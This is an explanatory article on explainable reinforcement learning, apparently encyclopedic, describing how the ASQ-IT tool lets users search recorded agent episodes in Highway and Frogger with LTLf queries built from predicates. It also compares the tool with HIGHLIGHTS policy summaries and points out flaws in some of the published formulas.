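# Searching an agent's recorded behaviour by start and end conditions

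## Agents, recorded episodes and explanation by showing clips

Querying recorded behaviour is a way to find out how a trained AI agent acts. Someone runs the agent many times in a simulator and keeps the recordings. A user then describes how a stretch of behaviour should begin and end and what should hold in between, and the software plays matching video clips. The method belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a field that exists because training usually produces a neural network, and nobody can tell what the agent will do by looking at the numbers inside it. The best-documented tool of this kind is ASQ-IT, which three researchers in Israel first described in 2023.

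### An agent and its episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring more of it. For example, an agent might drive a simulated car on a four-lane highway. At each time step, the simulator gives the agent the current *state*, which consists of the position and speed of its own car and of the nearest cars. The agent responds with an *action*, such as slowing down or changing lane. The simulator then moves all the cars forward one time step, which produces a new state, and gives the agent a reward, perhaps a small one for going fast and a heavy penalty for a crash.

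Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The next state is uncertain because the agent does not control the other cars. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The speeds matter for this assumption because a still picture of the highway would not show which car is closing on which. An agent that received only the picture would need some memory of earlier frames.

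The *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The designer writes the reward but leaves the policy to training, so they may not know how the agent will behave. For example, a designer who rewards speed and penalises crashes may not know whether the car will stay behind a slower one or weave across three lanes to pass it, since either behaviour could earn a high reward.

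An *episode* is one run of the agent from start to finish. Some tasks have a natural end. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a robot's episode ends when the robot reaches its goal or falls. Highway driving has no natural end, so whoever sets up the simulation has to impose one, such as a time limit. The *trace* of an episode is the ordered record of its states, with or without the actions. A *clip* is any unbroken stretch of a trace, shown as video with one frame per state. A library of traces is always a sample, so its clips cannot show the actions the policy gives for states the agent never reached during recording.

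### One decision, or a manner of driving

Suppose the car brakes hard with nothing in front of it. Researchers call an explanation of that single decision a *local* explanation. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) gives two examples of local methods. One highlights the pixels of a game screen that matter most to the agent's choice, and the other splits the expected reward into components to show how each one affects the action. A developer deciding whether to release the car or retrain it needs to know how it behaves more generally, such as how it overtakes and what it does in dense traffic. A *global* explanation addresses the policy as a whole, which even a good explanation of one braking manoeuvre does not do.

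One way to explain a policy globally is to replace the network with something readable, such as a decision tree that imitates it. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) describes a trade-off between how accurately the stand-in reproduces the policy and how easily a person can read it. Clips avoid this trade-off because they show the agent's own behaviour, but viewers have to find the pattern unaided and can take in only a limited number of clips. Experiments cited in *SySLLM* found that people's conclusions about a policy depend heavily on which examples they see.

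Someone has to choose which clips to show, because a viewer may give up on a full recording before anything interesting happens. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that might be stuck in traffic for an hour. A *policy summary* is a small set of clips that a fixed rule selects for the viewer. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats policy summaries as a separate class of explanation methods.

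### HIGHLIGHTS: selection by a fixed rule

The rule that Amir and Amir proposed picks the moments at which the choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and its worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), where the maximum and the minimum run over all actions a.

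Their example is a highway exit; the numbers here are invented. A driver approaching the right exit might expect 90 points from taking it and 40 from driving past, because the detour is long. The importance is then 50. On a city street where the next turn is nearly as good, the values might be 90 and 88, so the importance is only 2.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes I(s) at every step. It keeps a list with room for a set number of clips. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one on the list only if it is more important. Each clip also includes the states around the chosen one, because a viewer learns very little from a single frame. In the experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, with 30 states up to and including the important one and ten after it. After choosing a state, the algorithm waited 50 states before considering another,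 so that clips would not overlap. Because important moments often resemble one another, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state on the list and replaces that state if the new one is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the method on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained three agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time, and asked which agent they would like to play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better player were about twelve times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the opening of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically clear for only one of the three pairings, but in a second experiment, with 48 people, it held for all three. The opening clips did worst on the pairing that should have been easiest, the weakest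 agent against the strongest. Viewers often described the strongest agent as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game, which would mean the opening clips misled viewers about how it played overall.

Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For one pairing, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir guess that this is because someone who watches a short summary does not know what is missing from it. This seems to be the main weakness of a fixed selection. Suppose a viewer suspects, after five clips, that the car drives badly whenever it is in lane 2 with another car alongside. She would like to see more clips of that situation, as well as clips of lane 2 with no car alongside, since those could prove her wrong. She can't ask for either, because the summary contains only the five clips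 with the largest gaps.

The gaps come from the agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent may have small gaps at the moments that would worry a person, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. The formula can also give high importance to states that few people would need explained. In a small version of Pac-Man that *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses as a test case, it did this for states with Pac-Man right next to food, because eating the food and turning away from it differ greatly in value.

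*Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent rule of this kind, which scores whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of single states. It multiplies the Q-value gap at each step by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then averages over the trajectory. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the five trajectories with the highest scores earned 207 points on average. The five picked by the Q-value gap alone averaged 117, and all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. The recordings covered the whole of training, including bad attempts, and F and colleagues concede that the ranking offers less insight once an agent is fully trained and its runs are nearly identical in quality. The score is useful for seeing an agent at its best, but it leads viewers away from faults, and they still have no control over which trajectories it selects.

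### ASQ-IT: letting the user ask

Amir and Amir ended their 2018 paper with a plan for interfaces that would let people adjust a summary and explore how an agent behaves in different states. A year later, *Summarizing agent strategies*, by Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, described summarization as a collaboration between agents and people. ASQ-IT ("Agent System Queries Interactive explanaTions") puts that idea into practice. Ofra Amir, a co-author of HIGHLIGHTS, and Yotam Amitai, both at the Technion, built it with Guy Avni, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa. They presented a first version in a January 2023 preprint, *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023). The journal article, *ASQ-IT* (2024), came out in *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024, and the latest online version dates from 2025.

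Amitai and colleagues draw on social science to argue for letting users ask questions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. One of his four main findings is that explanations are social, meaning that one person passes knowledge to another through conversation or other interaction and fits it to what they think the other believes. Amitai and colleagues conclude that a tool should let its user ask a question, look at the answer and ask again, whereas most existing methods answer questions researchers chose. They also cite evidence that interaction and exploration make people less likely to over-rely on AI.

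The inference is reasonable, but ASQ-IT draws on only some of Miller's findings. Miller also found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that statistical generalisations do not satisfy them without a causal explanation. Users of ASQ-IT cannot ask why an agent did something, so they have to request clips of its behaviour and work out an explanation themselves.

The user builds a query by choosing predicates from drop-down menus. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a state, such as "the agent is in lane 1". The software turns the choices into a temporal logic formula and searches the recordings for stretches that satisfy it. ASQ-IT requires only a simulator in which to run the agent, so the network, the reward and the transition probabilities can all be unknown. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, it doesn't use Q-values, the agent's estimates of what each action is worth.

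Amitai and colleagues built versions for two environments. In Highway, the agent's car is a green rectangle among blue ones on a four-lane road, with lane 1 at the top of the screen and lane 4 at the bottom. The researchers trained agents with different reward functions, such as rewards for speed or for keeping to the right-hand lane, so the cars drove differently. Highway has no fixed objective, which makes a car's behaviour hard to guess in advance, but participants need little instruction to follow what they see. Both published user studies used Highway.

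Pilot studies used Frogger, a video game in which a frog hops up, down, left or right from the bottom of the screen towards an empty lilypad at the top. It has to cross a road with moving cars and then a river, where it must jump from log to log. Because the goal is simple, odd behaviour is easy to notice, and the researchers saw that their frog sometimes hopped downwards for no apparent reason. A user could ask for clips in which the frog hops down although the road just ahead is free, or for clips in which it never hops down.

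In an example from Highway, a user builds one question on another. She wants to know how the agent changes lanes, so she sets lane 1 for the start of the clip and lane 4 for the end, and leaves everything else open. She gets clips of the green car moving from the top lane to the bottom one. She then wonders how it manages in heavier traffic, so she keeps both lanes and adds the condition that the agent must be behind another car for the entire clip. The new clips show the same crossing under that condition.

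The software only checks for a car ahead in the agent's current lane, so the agent may be following a different car after every lane change. Amitai and colleagues say the user gains insight into how the agent adjusts its lane changes when it follows another vehicle. That is a generous reading, because she has seen only a handful of completed crossings. A crossing that the agent abandoned in lane 3 doesn't match her query, so it doesn't appear. The clips also don't show whether the car in front influenced the manoeuvre or merely happened to be there.

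## Recording episodes and labelling their states

The people who set up ASQ-IT record and label the agent's episodes before any user opens the query menus. Their choices limit which clips a query can return, however well the user words it.

### Building the clip library

The set-up has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent in the simulator for many episodes.
2. Store each episode as a trace, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where each s is a full state.
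3. Apply every predicate to every state. P(s) is the set of predicates that are true in state s, so a car in the top lane with another car in front of it has P(s) = {lane-1, behind}.
4. Store the sequence of label sets, P(s₁), P(s₂), …, P(sₙ), next to the trace.

The clip library stores every episode twice, once as full states and once as label sets, with the same step numbers in both. The search uses only the label sets. If the label sets from step 12 to step 20 match a query, the tool plays the video of those steps without showing the labels.

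In their preprint, Amitai and colleagues joined all the traces end to end into one long trace. A search of this trace could in principle return a clip that starts in one episode and ends in the next, with the cars jumping to new places at the join. In the later version, they searched each trace separately, which prevents this.

Besides the simulator, the set-up requires code for each predicate. This code must be able to read the state, but the policy, the reward and the transition probabilities can remain black boxes. For example, code that tests whether a car is in lane 1 needs the car's position as a number, which a simulator already has. With camera footage of a real road, software would first have to recognise the cars and lanes, and its mistakes would end up in the labels.

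The people recording also have to decide how often to label. In the Farama Foundation's simulated highway, an episode lasts 40 seconds by default, according to the documentation page *Highway*. The agent makes one decision per second, while the simulator updates the cars' positions 15 times per second, so an episode without a crash contains about 40 decisions and 600 simulated frames. Ordinary recording software keeps only one frame per decision, which makes the video look jerky and too fast. The Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how to capture the frames in between. If the video then has 15 frames per decision but only one set of labels, the software has to convert between decisions and frames when it cuts a clip. Labelling once per second would also miss a car that pulled in ahead and left again between two labels.

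### From positions to labels

In Highway, the state is a table with one row for the agent's car and one for each of the nearest other cars. The Farama Foundation's *Observations*, another page of the simulator's documentation, gives these example values. Here x is the position along the road and y is the position across it. The last column has been added to the original example.

| Car | x | y | Speed along the road | Lane |
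|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2 |
| Car A | −10.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 2 |
| Car B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 3 |
| Car C | 22.2 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 4 |

The predicate lane-1 is true when the agent's y-value falls inside the range chosen for lane 1. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.lane* sets the default lane width to 4 metres. If the middle of the top lane is at y = 0, lane 1 runs from −2 to 2, lane 2 from 2 to 6, lane 3 from 6 to 10 and lane 4 from 10 to 14. The agent's y is 4, so lane-2 is true and the other three lane predicates are false. During a lane change, the label switches when the car's y crosses the boundary, even though the car is still partly in its old lane.

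To evaluate `behind`, the code finds the other cars whose y puts them in the agent's lane, then compares their x with the agent's. Car A is in lane 2 but has a smaller x, so it is following the agent. Cars B and C are further along the road but in other lanes. No car is ahead of the agent in its own lane, so `behind` is false and the label set is `{lane-2}`. If Car B moved to y = 4, the label set would become `{lane-2, behind}`.

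As Amitai and colleagues describe it, the test for behind ignores distance, so a car 8 metres ahead and a car 80 metres ahead produce the same label if both appear in the table. However, the table may leave cars out. By default, the Farama Foundation's code gives the agent rows for only five cars, including its own, and none for cars behind it. If four cars in other lanes were closer than the one ahead in lane 2, that car would have no row, and behind would be false although the video might well show a car in front. A predicate for being in front of another car could not work without rows for the cars behind. Whoever writes the predicates can avoid both problems by changing the defaults or by reading positions from the simulator instead of the agent's input.

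### Actions as labels in Frogger

The Frogger state is longer and includes the score, the number of lives, the frog's position, size and orientation, the same details for every car and log, and the type of terrain on each side of the frog. Most of the predicates again describe where the frog is, such as on-road and before-river, or what is next to it, such as clear-above, car-below and log-left.

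Four other predicates describe the frog's actions. A hop downwards is not a property of any single state, so Amitai and colleagues define action-down as true in state s if the policy π chooses "down" there, that is, if π(s) = down. The software can record the choice during the episode or run the policy again on the stored state. Either way, the action becomes another yes-or-no fact about a state, so the query language needs no special notation for actions. The label applies to the state in which the agent chooses the action, so the frog's new position appears only in the next state.

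The Highway predicates describe the cars' positions but not the agent's actions. A lane change is still easy to find because it changes the lane label. Braking usually leaves the lane and the order of the cars unchanged, so it may not change any labels.

### Who chooses the predicates

Amitai and colleagues give this job to a *domain expert*, someone who knows the environment well enough to decide which facts about it are worth naming. The expert writes each predicate once, as code, and the computer applies it to every state, so nobody labels states by hand.

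The choice of predicates also drew on pilot studies, in which Amitai and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words which behaviours would be problematic, which would be good and which they were curious to see. Some answers could not be searched for as written. One person wrote "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which doesn't specify how many steps count as taking time. Another wanted to see the frog get past the obstacle "the fastest", which requires comparing crossings and so cannot be tested on a single state. The Highway answers were easier to use. Participants often mentioned the agent's lane and its position relative to other cars, such as behind or in front of one, and these became the predicates.

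When Amitai and colleagues later asked users of the finished Highway interface what was missing, most wanted to control the agent's speed and its distance from other cars. Predicates for both would be simple to add, because the state table already contains speeds and positions. A predicate called close, for example, could be true whenever the next car in the lane is less than 15 metres ahead. The expert would have to choose this threshold, and gaps of 14.9 and 15.1 metres would get different labels although they look the same on screen. More predicates would also make the menus longer, and the same participants generally preferred fewer options.

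Other participants were curious how the agent would react to obstacles, merging lanes or emergency vehicles. These never occur in the recordings, so no predicate could find them. Studying them would require changing the simulator and recording again, whereas adding the predicate "close" would only require running new code over the stored states.

### What the labels leave out

With four lane predicates and behind, a Highway state can have only eight different label sets, because the car is in one of four lanes and either has a car ahead or doesn't. An enormous number of different states share each set. Here are two of them, with invented numbers:

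| | Agent's lane | Distance to the car ahead | Agent's speed | Speed of the car ahead | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 20 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | {lane-2, behind} |
| State 2 | 2 | 20 m | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | {lane-2, behind} |

In state 1, the agent is following at a steady distance. In state 2, it is gaining 10 metres every second and will hit the other car within two seconds unless one of them acts. The policy receives the speeds as input, so it can distinguish the two states and may brake in state 2 but carry on in state 1. A search cannot distinguish them. A user who asks for clips that start with {lane-2, behind} would get both kinds and might think the agent brakes at random. She may notice the difference in speed when she watches the videos, but she can't search for more clips that start like state 2.

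A longer invented example shows a whole labelled trace of ten steps in Highway, which is ten seconds of driving at one decision per second.

| Step | Label set | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {lane-1} | The agent is in the top lane with no car ahead |
| 2 | {lane-1, behind} | Another car has pulled in ahead |
| 3 | {lane-1, behind} | The agent is still behind it |
| 4 | {lane-2, behind} | The agent has moved to lane 2, where there is also a car ahead |
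| 5 | {lane-2} | The car ahead has left lane 2 |
| 6 | {lane-3} | The agent has moved to lane 3 |
| 7 | {lane-4} | The agent has reached the bottom lane |
| 8 | {lane-4, behind} | A car has pulled in ahead |
| 9 | {lane-3} | The agent has moved back up to lane 3 |
| 10 | {lane-4} | The agent is in the bottom lane again, with no car ahead |

The search could use only the middle column. Steps 8 to 10 look like overtaking, in which the agent pulls out, passes the car and returns to its lane. But the same three label sets would result if the other car left lane 4 while the agent was in lane 3. Someone who wanted clips of overtaking would need to add another predicate or watch the clips and sort them by hand.

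### How many episodes to record

A larger library contains more of what the agent does, and for a single kind of event the gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the event happens in a fraction p of all episodes. One episode lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent of one another, all N of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the library contains the event at least once is therefore

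1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an event happens in 1 episode in 1,000, a library of 300 episodes has a 26% chance of containing it, and a library of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At the simulator's default length, 3,000 episodes come to about 33 hours of driving. A library of that size contains only three episodes with the event on average, and the chance of it containing four or more is about 35%. One clip may be enough to show that an event can happen, but a user who wants to know when it happens needs several, and will probably want them from different kinds of traffic.

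The formula also helps interpret queries that return nothing. An event that happens in 1 episode in 100 has about a 5% chance of being absent from 300 recordings. If a query about crashes in lane 2 finds no clips in a library of that size, the user has some reason to think that such crashes happen in fewer than 1 episode in 100, but not that they never happen. If the policy never takes the car into lane 2, p is zero and recording more episodes won't produce a clip. Amitai and colleagues don't give the number of episodes in their library (the 2,000 they mention for each agent were for training), so readers can't work out how rare an event would have to be for their users to miss it.

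The calculation assumes that episodes are independent, but careless recording can make them dependent. If every episode starts with the same cars in the same places and the simulator adds no randomness afterwards, a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state will produce the same episode every time, and 3,000 recordings will give no more information than one. The value of p also depends on the simulated traffic. An agent that rarely gets boxed in on a quiet road may often get boxed in on a crowded one, so the calculation applies only to the conditions used for recording.

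Recording a rare situation need not take thousands of episodes. The simulator has settings for the starting lane and traffic density, so a developer who suspects trouble in lane 2 could repeatedly start the car there in heavy traffic. If the rare event then occurred in 1 episode in 10, 30 recordings would give a 96% chance of capturing it at least once. Amitai and colleagues mention related work on finding weaknesses and unusual behaviour. Rupprecht and colleagues (2019) use a generative model, a network that produces new examples, to create states in which an agent may show its weaknesses. Alamdari and colleagues (2020) search for unusual traces that fit a user's specification. Their method requires a description of the environment and a good deal of manual work.

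Targeted recordings distort the frequencies in the library. Suppose that 3,000 ordinary episodes contain the event three times and that a developer adds 300 targeted ones, which contain it 30 times. The event now appears in 33 of 3,300 episodes, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the rate in ordinary episodes. A user who sees so many clips of the car in trouble would think the problem far more common than it is. The developer could prevent this by marking each trace as ordinary or targeted and using only the ordinary ones to calculate how often an event happens. Targeted starts can also put the car somewhere its own policy would never have taken it. A clip from such a start shows how the agent behaves in that position, but is not evidence that it would ever get there by itself.

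## What a query can say

ASQ-IT turns a user's menu choices into a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, which the user never sees. A clip matches if the formula is true of its sequence of label sets. A few of the formulas that Amitai and colleagues published require something other than what the menu wording suggests.

### Statements about sequences

Ordinary logic can express that the agent is in lane 1 with a car ahead, but not that it has a car ahead until it reaches lane 4. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds words for time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for specifying computer programs. Engineers use it mainly for verification, writing down what a system must do and trying to prove that a model of the system does it. LTL describes infinite sequences, and a variant called LTLf uses the same notation for finite ones. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic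 on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines how the ending changes the meaning of some formulas and what LTLf cannot express.

A formula is true or false of a whole clip. In the list below, a and b stand for any formulas.

- `lane-1`, or any other single predicate (an *atom*), is true of a clip if it is true in the first frame.
- `¬a` ("not a") is true if a is false, and `a ∧ b` ("a and b") is true if both are true.
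- `X a` ("next a") is true if the clip has a second frame and a is true from there.
- `a U b` ("a until b") is true if b is true in some frame and a is true in every frame before it.
- `F a` ("eventually a") is true if a is true in at least one frame.
- `G a` ("always a") is true if a is true in every frame.

`F a` is short for `True U a`, where True is a condition that every frame meets. `G a` is short for `¬F ¬a`, which means that a is never false. Formulas can also contain other formulas. For instance, `XX lane-1` applies X to `X lane-1`, and is true if the agent is in lane 1 in the third frame.

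Amitai and colleagues illustrate the logic with two clips of three frames each, using only the predicates lane-1 and behind:

- Clip A: {lane-1}, {lane-1}, {}
- Clip B: {lane-1}, {lane-1}, {lane-1, behind}

In clip A, the agent has left lane 1 by the third frame and never has a car ahead. In clip B, it stays in lane 1 and a car appears ahead of it in the third frame.

| Formula | Meaning | Clip A | Clip B |
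|---|---|---|---|
| `X lane-1` | The agent is in lane 1 in the second frame | True | True |
| `XX lane-1` | The agent is in lane 1 in the third frame | False | True |
| `F behind` | There is a car ahead in at least one frame | False | True |
| `G lane-1` | The agent is in lane 1 in every frame | False | True |
| `lane-1 U behind` | A car appears ahead at some point, and the agent is in lane 1 in every frame before that | False | True |
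| `G ¬behind` | There is no car ahead in any frame | True | False |

The latest online version of the ASQ-IT paper mistakenly swaps the two verdicts on `G lane-1`. By the paper's definition, clip A fails the test because the agent is outside lane 1 in the last frame.

The paper's definition of "until" also differs from the usual one. In both the preprint and the later version, a must still be true in the frame where b becomes true. De Giacomo and Vardi require a only in the frames before that, as do Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) in their definition for endless sequences. The difference doesn't affect clip B, because the agent is still in lane 1 when the car appears. It does affect `lane-1 U lane-2`. On the usual definition, the formula means that the agent stays in lane 1 until it enters lane 2. On the printed one, no clip could ever satisfy it, because the agent would have to be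 in both lanes in the same frame. The printed definition is probably a slip. Amitai and colleagues converted their formulas with existing software, which most likely follows the usual definition, but they don't discuss the point. ("Until" is easy to get wrong: De Giacomo and Vardi reverse its two sides when they explain it in words, although their formal definition is correct.)

### What "eventually always" means when a clip ends

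To find clips that end in lane 4, ASQ-IT uses the formula `FG lane-4`, or "eventually always lane 4". Because a clip is finite, the formula only requires the agent to be in lane 4 in the last frame. In an endless sequence, it would require the agent to stay in lane 4 forever from some point on.

On a clip, `FG lane-4` means only that the agent is in lane 4 in the last frame. The formula is true when there is a frame from which the agent stays in lane 4 until the end. Any such stretch includes the last frame, so the agent must be in lane 4 there. Conversely, if the agent is in lane 4 in the last frame, that frame alone is such a stretch, so the formula is true.

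De Giacomo and Vardi give this as an example of familiar formulas changing their meaning on finite traces. In an endless sequence, `GF lane-4` means that the agent keeps coming back to lane 4, however often it leaves. On a clip, it means the same as `FG lane-4`.

The formula therefore does the job Amitai and colleagues need it to do, but it cannot separate an agent that settles in a lane from one that happens to be there when the clip stops. In steps 6 to 10 of the ten-step trace from the previous section, the agent's lanes are 3, 4, 4, 3 and 4. That clip satisfies `FG lane-4` although the agent is still weaving. A user who wanted it to spend the last three frames in lane 4 would need a longer formula:

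`F(lane-4 ∧ X lane-4 ∧ XX(lane-4 ∧ Last))`

Here `Last` is De Giacomo and Vardi's abbreviation for `¬X True`, which means that there is no next frame.

### Three patterns for a query

Even engineers find it hard to write temporal formulas correctly, so many use *specification patterns*, which are ready-made formulas with gaps. An expert collects the forms that recur, and the engineer chooses one and fills in the gaps. The practice goes back at least to work by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues in 1998. Amitai and colleagues found only patterns designed for verification, so they developed their own for searching.

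Each pattern has a start condition s, an end condition e and a constraint c on what happens during the clip. A menu left blank adds no condition.

| Constraint | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| c changes | `(s ∧ c) ∧ F ¬c ∧ FG e` | The clip starts with s and c, c is false at some point, and the clip ends with e |
| c stays constant | `(s ∧ c) ∧ X(c U e)` | The clip starts with s and c, and c remains true until the clip ends with e |
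| c changes into d | `(s ∧ c ∧ ¬d) ∧ F(¬c ∧ d) ∧ FG e` | The clip starts with s and c but not d, later has d but not c, and ends with e |

Suppose a user asks for clips that start in lane 1 behind a car and end in lane 4, and chooses "behind" as the constraint. In the ten-step trace, the agent is in lane 1 behind a car in steps 2 and 3, and in lane 4 in steps 7, 8 and 10. A matching clip therefore has to start at step 2 or 3 and end at step 7, 8 or 10.

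If she chooses "changes", all six combinations match, because each includes step 5, where the car ahead has gone. The software may not show her all six, depending on how it searches. "Changes" requires only that the condition be false in at least one frame, so the clip from step 2 to step 8 matches even though the agent loses one car at step 5 and is behind another at the end.

If she chooses "stays constant", nothing matches. From either start, the agent would need a car ahead of it in every frame until it reached lane 4, but there is no car ahead in steps 5 and 6.

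The preprint had a weaker form of the first pattern, `(s ∧ c) ∧ XF(¬c ∧ F e)`. It requires the end condition to be true at some point after the change, but not necessarily in the last frame. The clip from step 2 to step 9 satisfies it because the agent is in lane 4 at step 7, even though the agent is in lane 3 when the clip ends. The later version corrected this by adding `FG e`.

The formula for "stays constant" still has no `FG e`, and it departs from its intended meaning in three ways. One concerns the last frame. Amitai and colleagues write that the agent is behind a car throughout the clip. Take this invented clip:

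{lane-1, behind}, {lane-2, behind}, {lane-3, behind}, {lane-4}

Under the usual definition of "until", the clip matches the query with "stays constant", because "behind" has to be true only before the agent reaches lane 4. It also matches the query with "changes", because there is no car ahead in the last frame. A user could choose either of two options that look like opposites and get the same video. The definition printed in the paper would exclude the clip from "stays constant".

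The other two problems arise under either definition. If the user leaves the end condition blank, e becomes True, which the second frame satisfies. The constraint then has no effect on later frames, so a clip could match even if the car ahead disappears for most of it. Amitai and colleagues don't say how the software treats a blank end condition, and it may well handle the case separately. The formula also allows a clip to continue after the end condition has been met and finish in another lane. In practice, the search looks for the earliest step at which a match is complete, which should prevent this.

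A simpler formula would avoid all three problems:

`s ∧ G c ∧ FG e`

It requires the start condition in the first frame, the constraint in every frame, and the end condition in the last. It would also make "stays constant" and "changes" true opposites, because `F ¬c` is the negation of `G c`.

### From free text to menus

The patterns and menus came from the pilot studies, in which many free-text descriptions were too ambiguous for a formal search. "The Frog maneuvers his way through the road" fits almost any successful crossing. "The Frog can jump longer" doesn't specify what the jump is longer than. The word "can" also causes difficulty because it refers to an ability, and a recording contains only the jumps the frog made.

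Amitai and colleagues then taught participants a template, which they filled in by typing into text boxes. It required a start state and an end state and allowed intermediate states or restrictions on what happened in between. A request for clips in which the frog crosses the river without turning back would have "frog before river" as its start state, "down" as a disallowed action and "frog above river" as its end state. Participants' requests became much better defined. The paper gives this translation into LTLf:

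`start → (¬disallowed) U end`

The arrow means "if … then", and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. Any clip that doesn't begin in the start state therefore satisfies the formula, whatever happens in it. For example, a clip of the frog being run over on the road would match a request for river crossings.

The ten-step trace contains 55 possible clips, including single frames. Only 17 start at step 2 or 3, where the agent is in lane 1 behind a car. If the template had that start state, the other 38 clips would wrongly match, whatever the user had entered in the other boxes.

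In verification, the same form is often exactly what an engineer wants. A rule such as "if there is a car close ahead, the agent does not accelerate" shouldn't count against the agent when the road is empty. Engineers do watch for rules that are true only because the "if" part never occurs, and Amitai and colleagues cite research on detecting them. A search needs clips in which the start state does occur, so the arrow should be "and":

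`start ∧ ((¬disallowed) U end)`

Amitai and colleagues don't comment on the problem, but all three of their final patterns join the start condition to the rest with "and".

The last step was to replace the text boxes with drop-down menus, which prevent typing errors, restrict users to queries the software can process and give them less to remember. The four lanes share one menu because the agent can be in only one lane at a time. A second menu lists the agent's possible positions relative to other cars. Choosing lane 1 and "behind" produces the start condition `lane-1 ∧ behind`.

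The Highway menus offer 5 starting positions relative to other cars, 5 starting lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 combinations of constraints:

5 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 40 = 30,000 possible queries.

For Frogger, Amitai and colleagues give a total of 10,935,000,000 queries without explaining how they calculated it. They cite both totals as evidence that users can express a great many queries. However, the totals reflect the number of menu options more than the range of questions users can ask. The Highway figure is a plain product of the option counts, so it presumably includes contradictions, such as starting in lane 1 while "lane 2" stays constant. All 30,000 Highway queries also have the same basic form of a start, an end and a constraint. None of the Frogger queries could find a longer jump, because no predicate describes jump length.

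Amitai and colleagues suggest that a large language model could one day translate free text into queries. They expect this to be easier for users but possibly less reliable, since menus limit people to what the tool can search. A language model might well turn "crosses the river without turning back" into a correct formula. For "can jump longer", the user would have to explain what she meant, or the model would have to guess.

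### What the menus leave out

Some questions that the search could handle have no menu option. The search can process any LTLf formula, so a developer could add an option by writing its formula.

Earlier versions of ASQ-IT let users specify intermediate states. Amitai and colleagues give the example of a zig-zag, in which the agent starts in lane 1, visits lane 4 and ends in lane 1:

`lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1)`

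They removed the option from the final interface, and participants in their second user study asked for something like it. The remaining menus can in fact express this particular zig-zag, if they allow any pair of lanes in the "changes into" constraint. The user would set lane 1 as both start and end and have "lane 1" change into "lane 4". The same trick finds the manoeuvre in steps 8 to 10 of the ten-step trace, in which the agent moves from lane 4 to lane 3 and back. It fails as soon as there is another stop. An agent that goes from lane 1 to lane 4, back to lane 1 and then to lane 4 again requires

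`lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F(lane-1 ∧ FG lane-4))`

and a query with only one "changes into" would also return agents that crossed the road once.

Participants also asked for a "not in" option, which is useful for testing a suspicion. Someone who thinks lane 2 causes trouble will want to see the agent in the same traffic but not in lane 2. The formula only needs `¬lane-2`, and the preprint by Amitai and colleagues uses `¬lane-1 ∧ behind` as an example start condition. Without this option, the user has to run separate queries for lanes 1, 3 and 4.

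Several constraints at once, another request, would also be easy to express, since "and" can join any number of conditions. Even the pilot participant who wanted to see the frog take time before jumping on a log could have had an answer, once someone had decided how long "time" is. If w stands for `before-river ∧ ¬action-up`, then

`w ∧ X w ∧ XX w ∧ F action-up`

finds clips in which the frog waits for at least three steps at the river before it hops upwards.

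Such options would complicate the interface. Adding "not in" for each of the four lanes would lengthen both lane menus from 5 options to 9 and raise the number of Highway queries from 30,000 to 97,200. Adding an intermediate state with 5 lane options and 5 position options would instead raise it to 750,000. Laypeople who tried the tool already wanted fewer options, so it may make sense to offer the extra ones only to developers.

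### What the predicates leave out

Other questions, such as Highway users' requests about speed, distance and braking cars, fail because the labels lack the necessary information. LTLf is not the obstacle, although Amitai and colleagues describe requests of this kind as complex or impossible to represent in it. If the labels included the predicates fast and slow, a clip in which the agent slows down would satisfy the simple formula `fast ∧ F slow`.

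The atoms of LTLf handle quantities poorly because each one is only true or false. For example, a user might want clips in which the agent slows by 10 metres per second within one second, whatever its starting speed. The software would have to subtract the speed in one frame from the speed in another, but a predicate in ASQ-IT tests only one state at a time. The expert could store the previous speed in each state and write a predicate for the difference, but would have to do this again for every new comparison and threshold.

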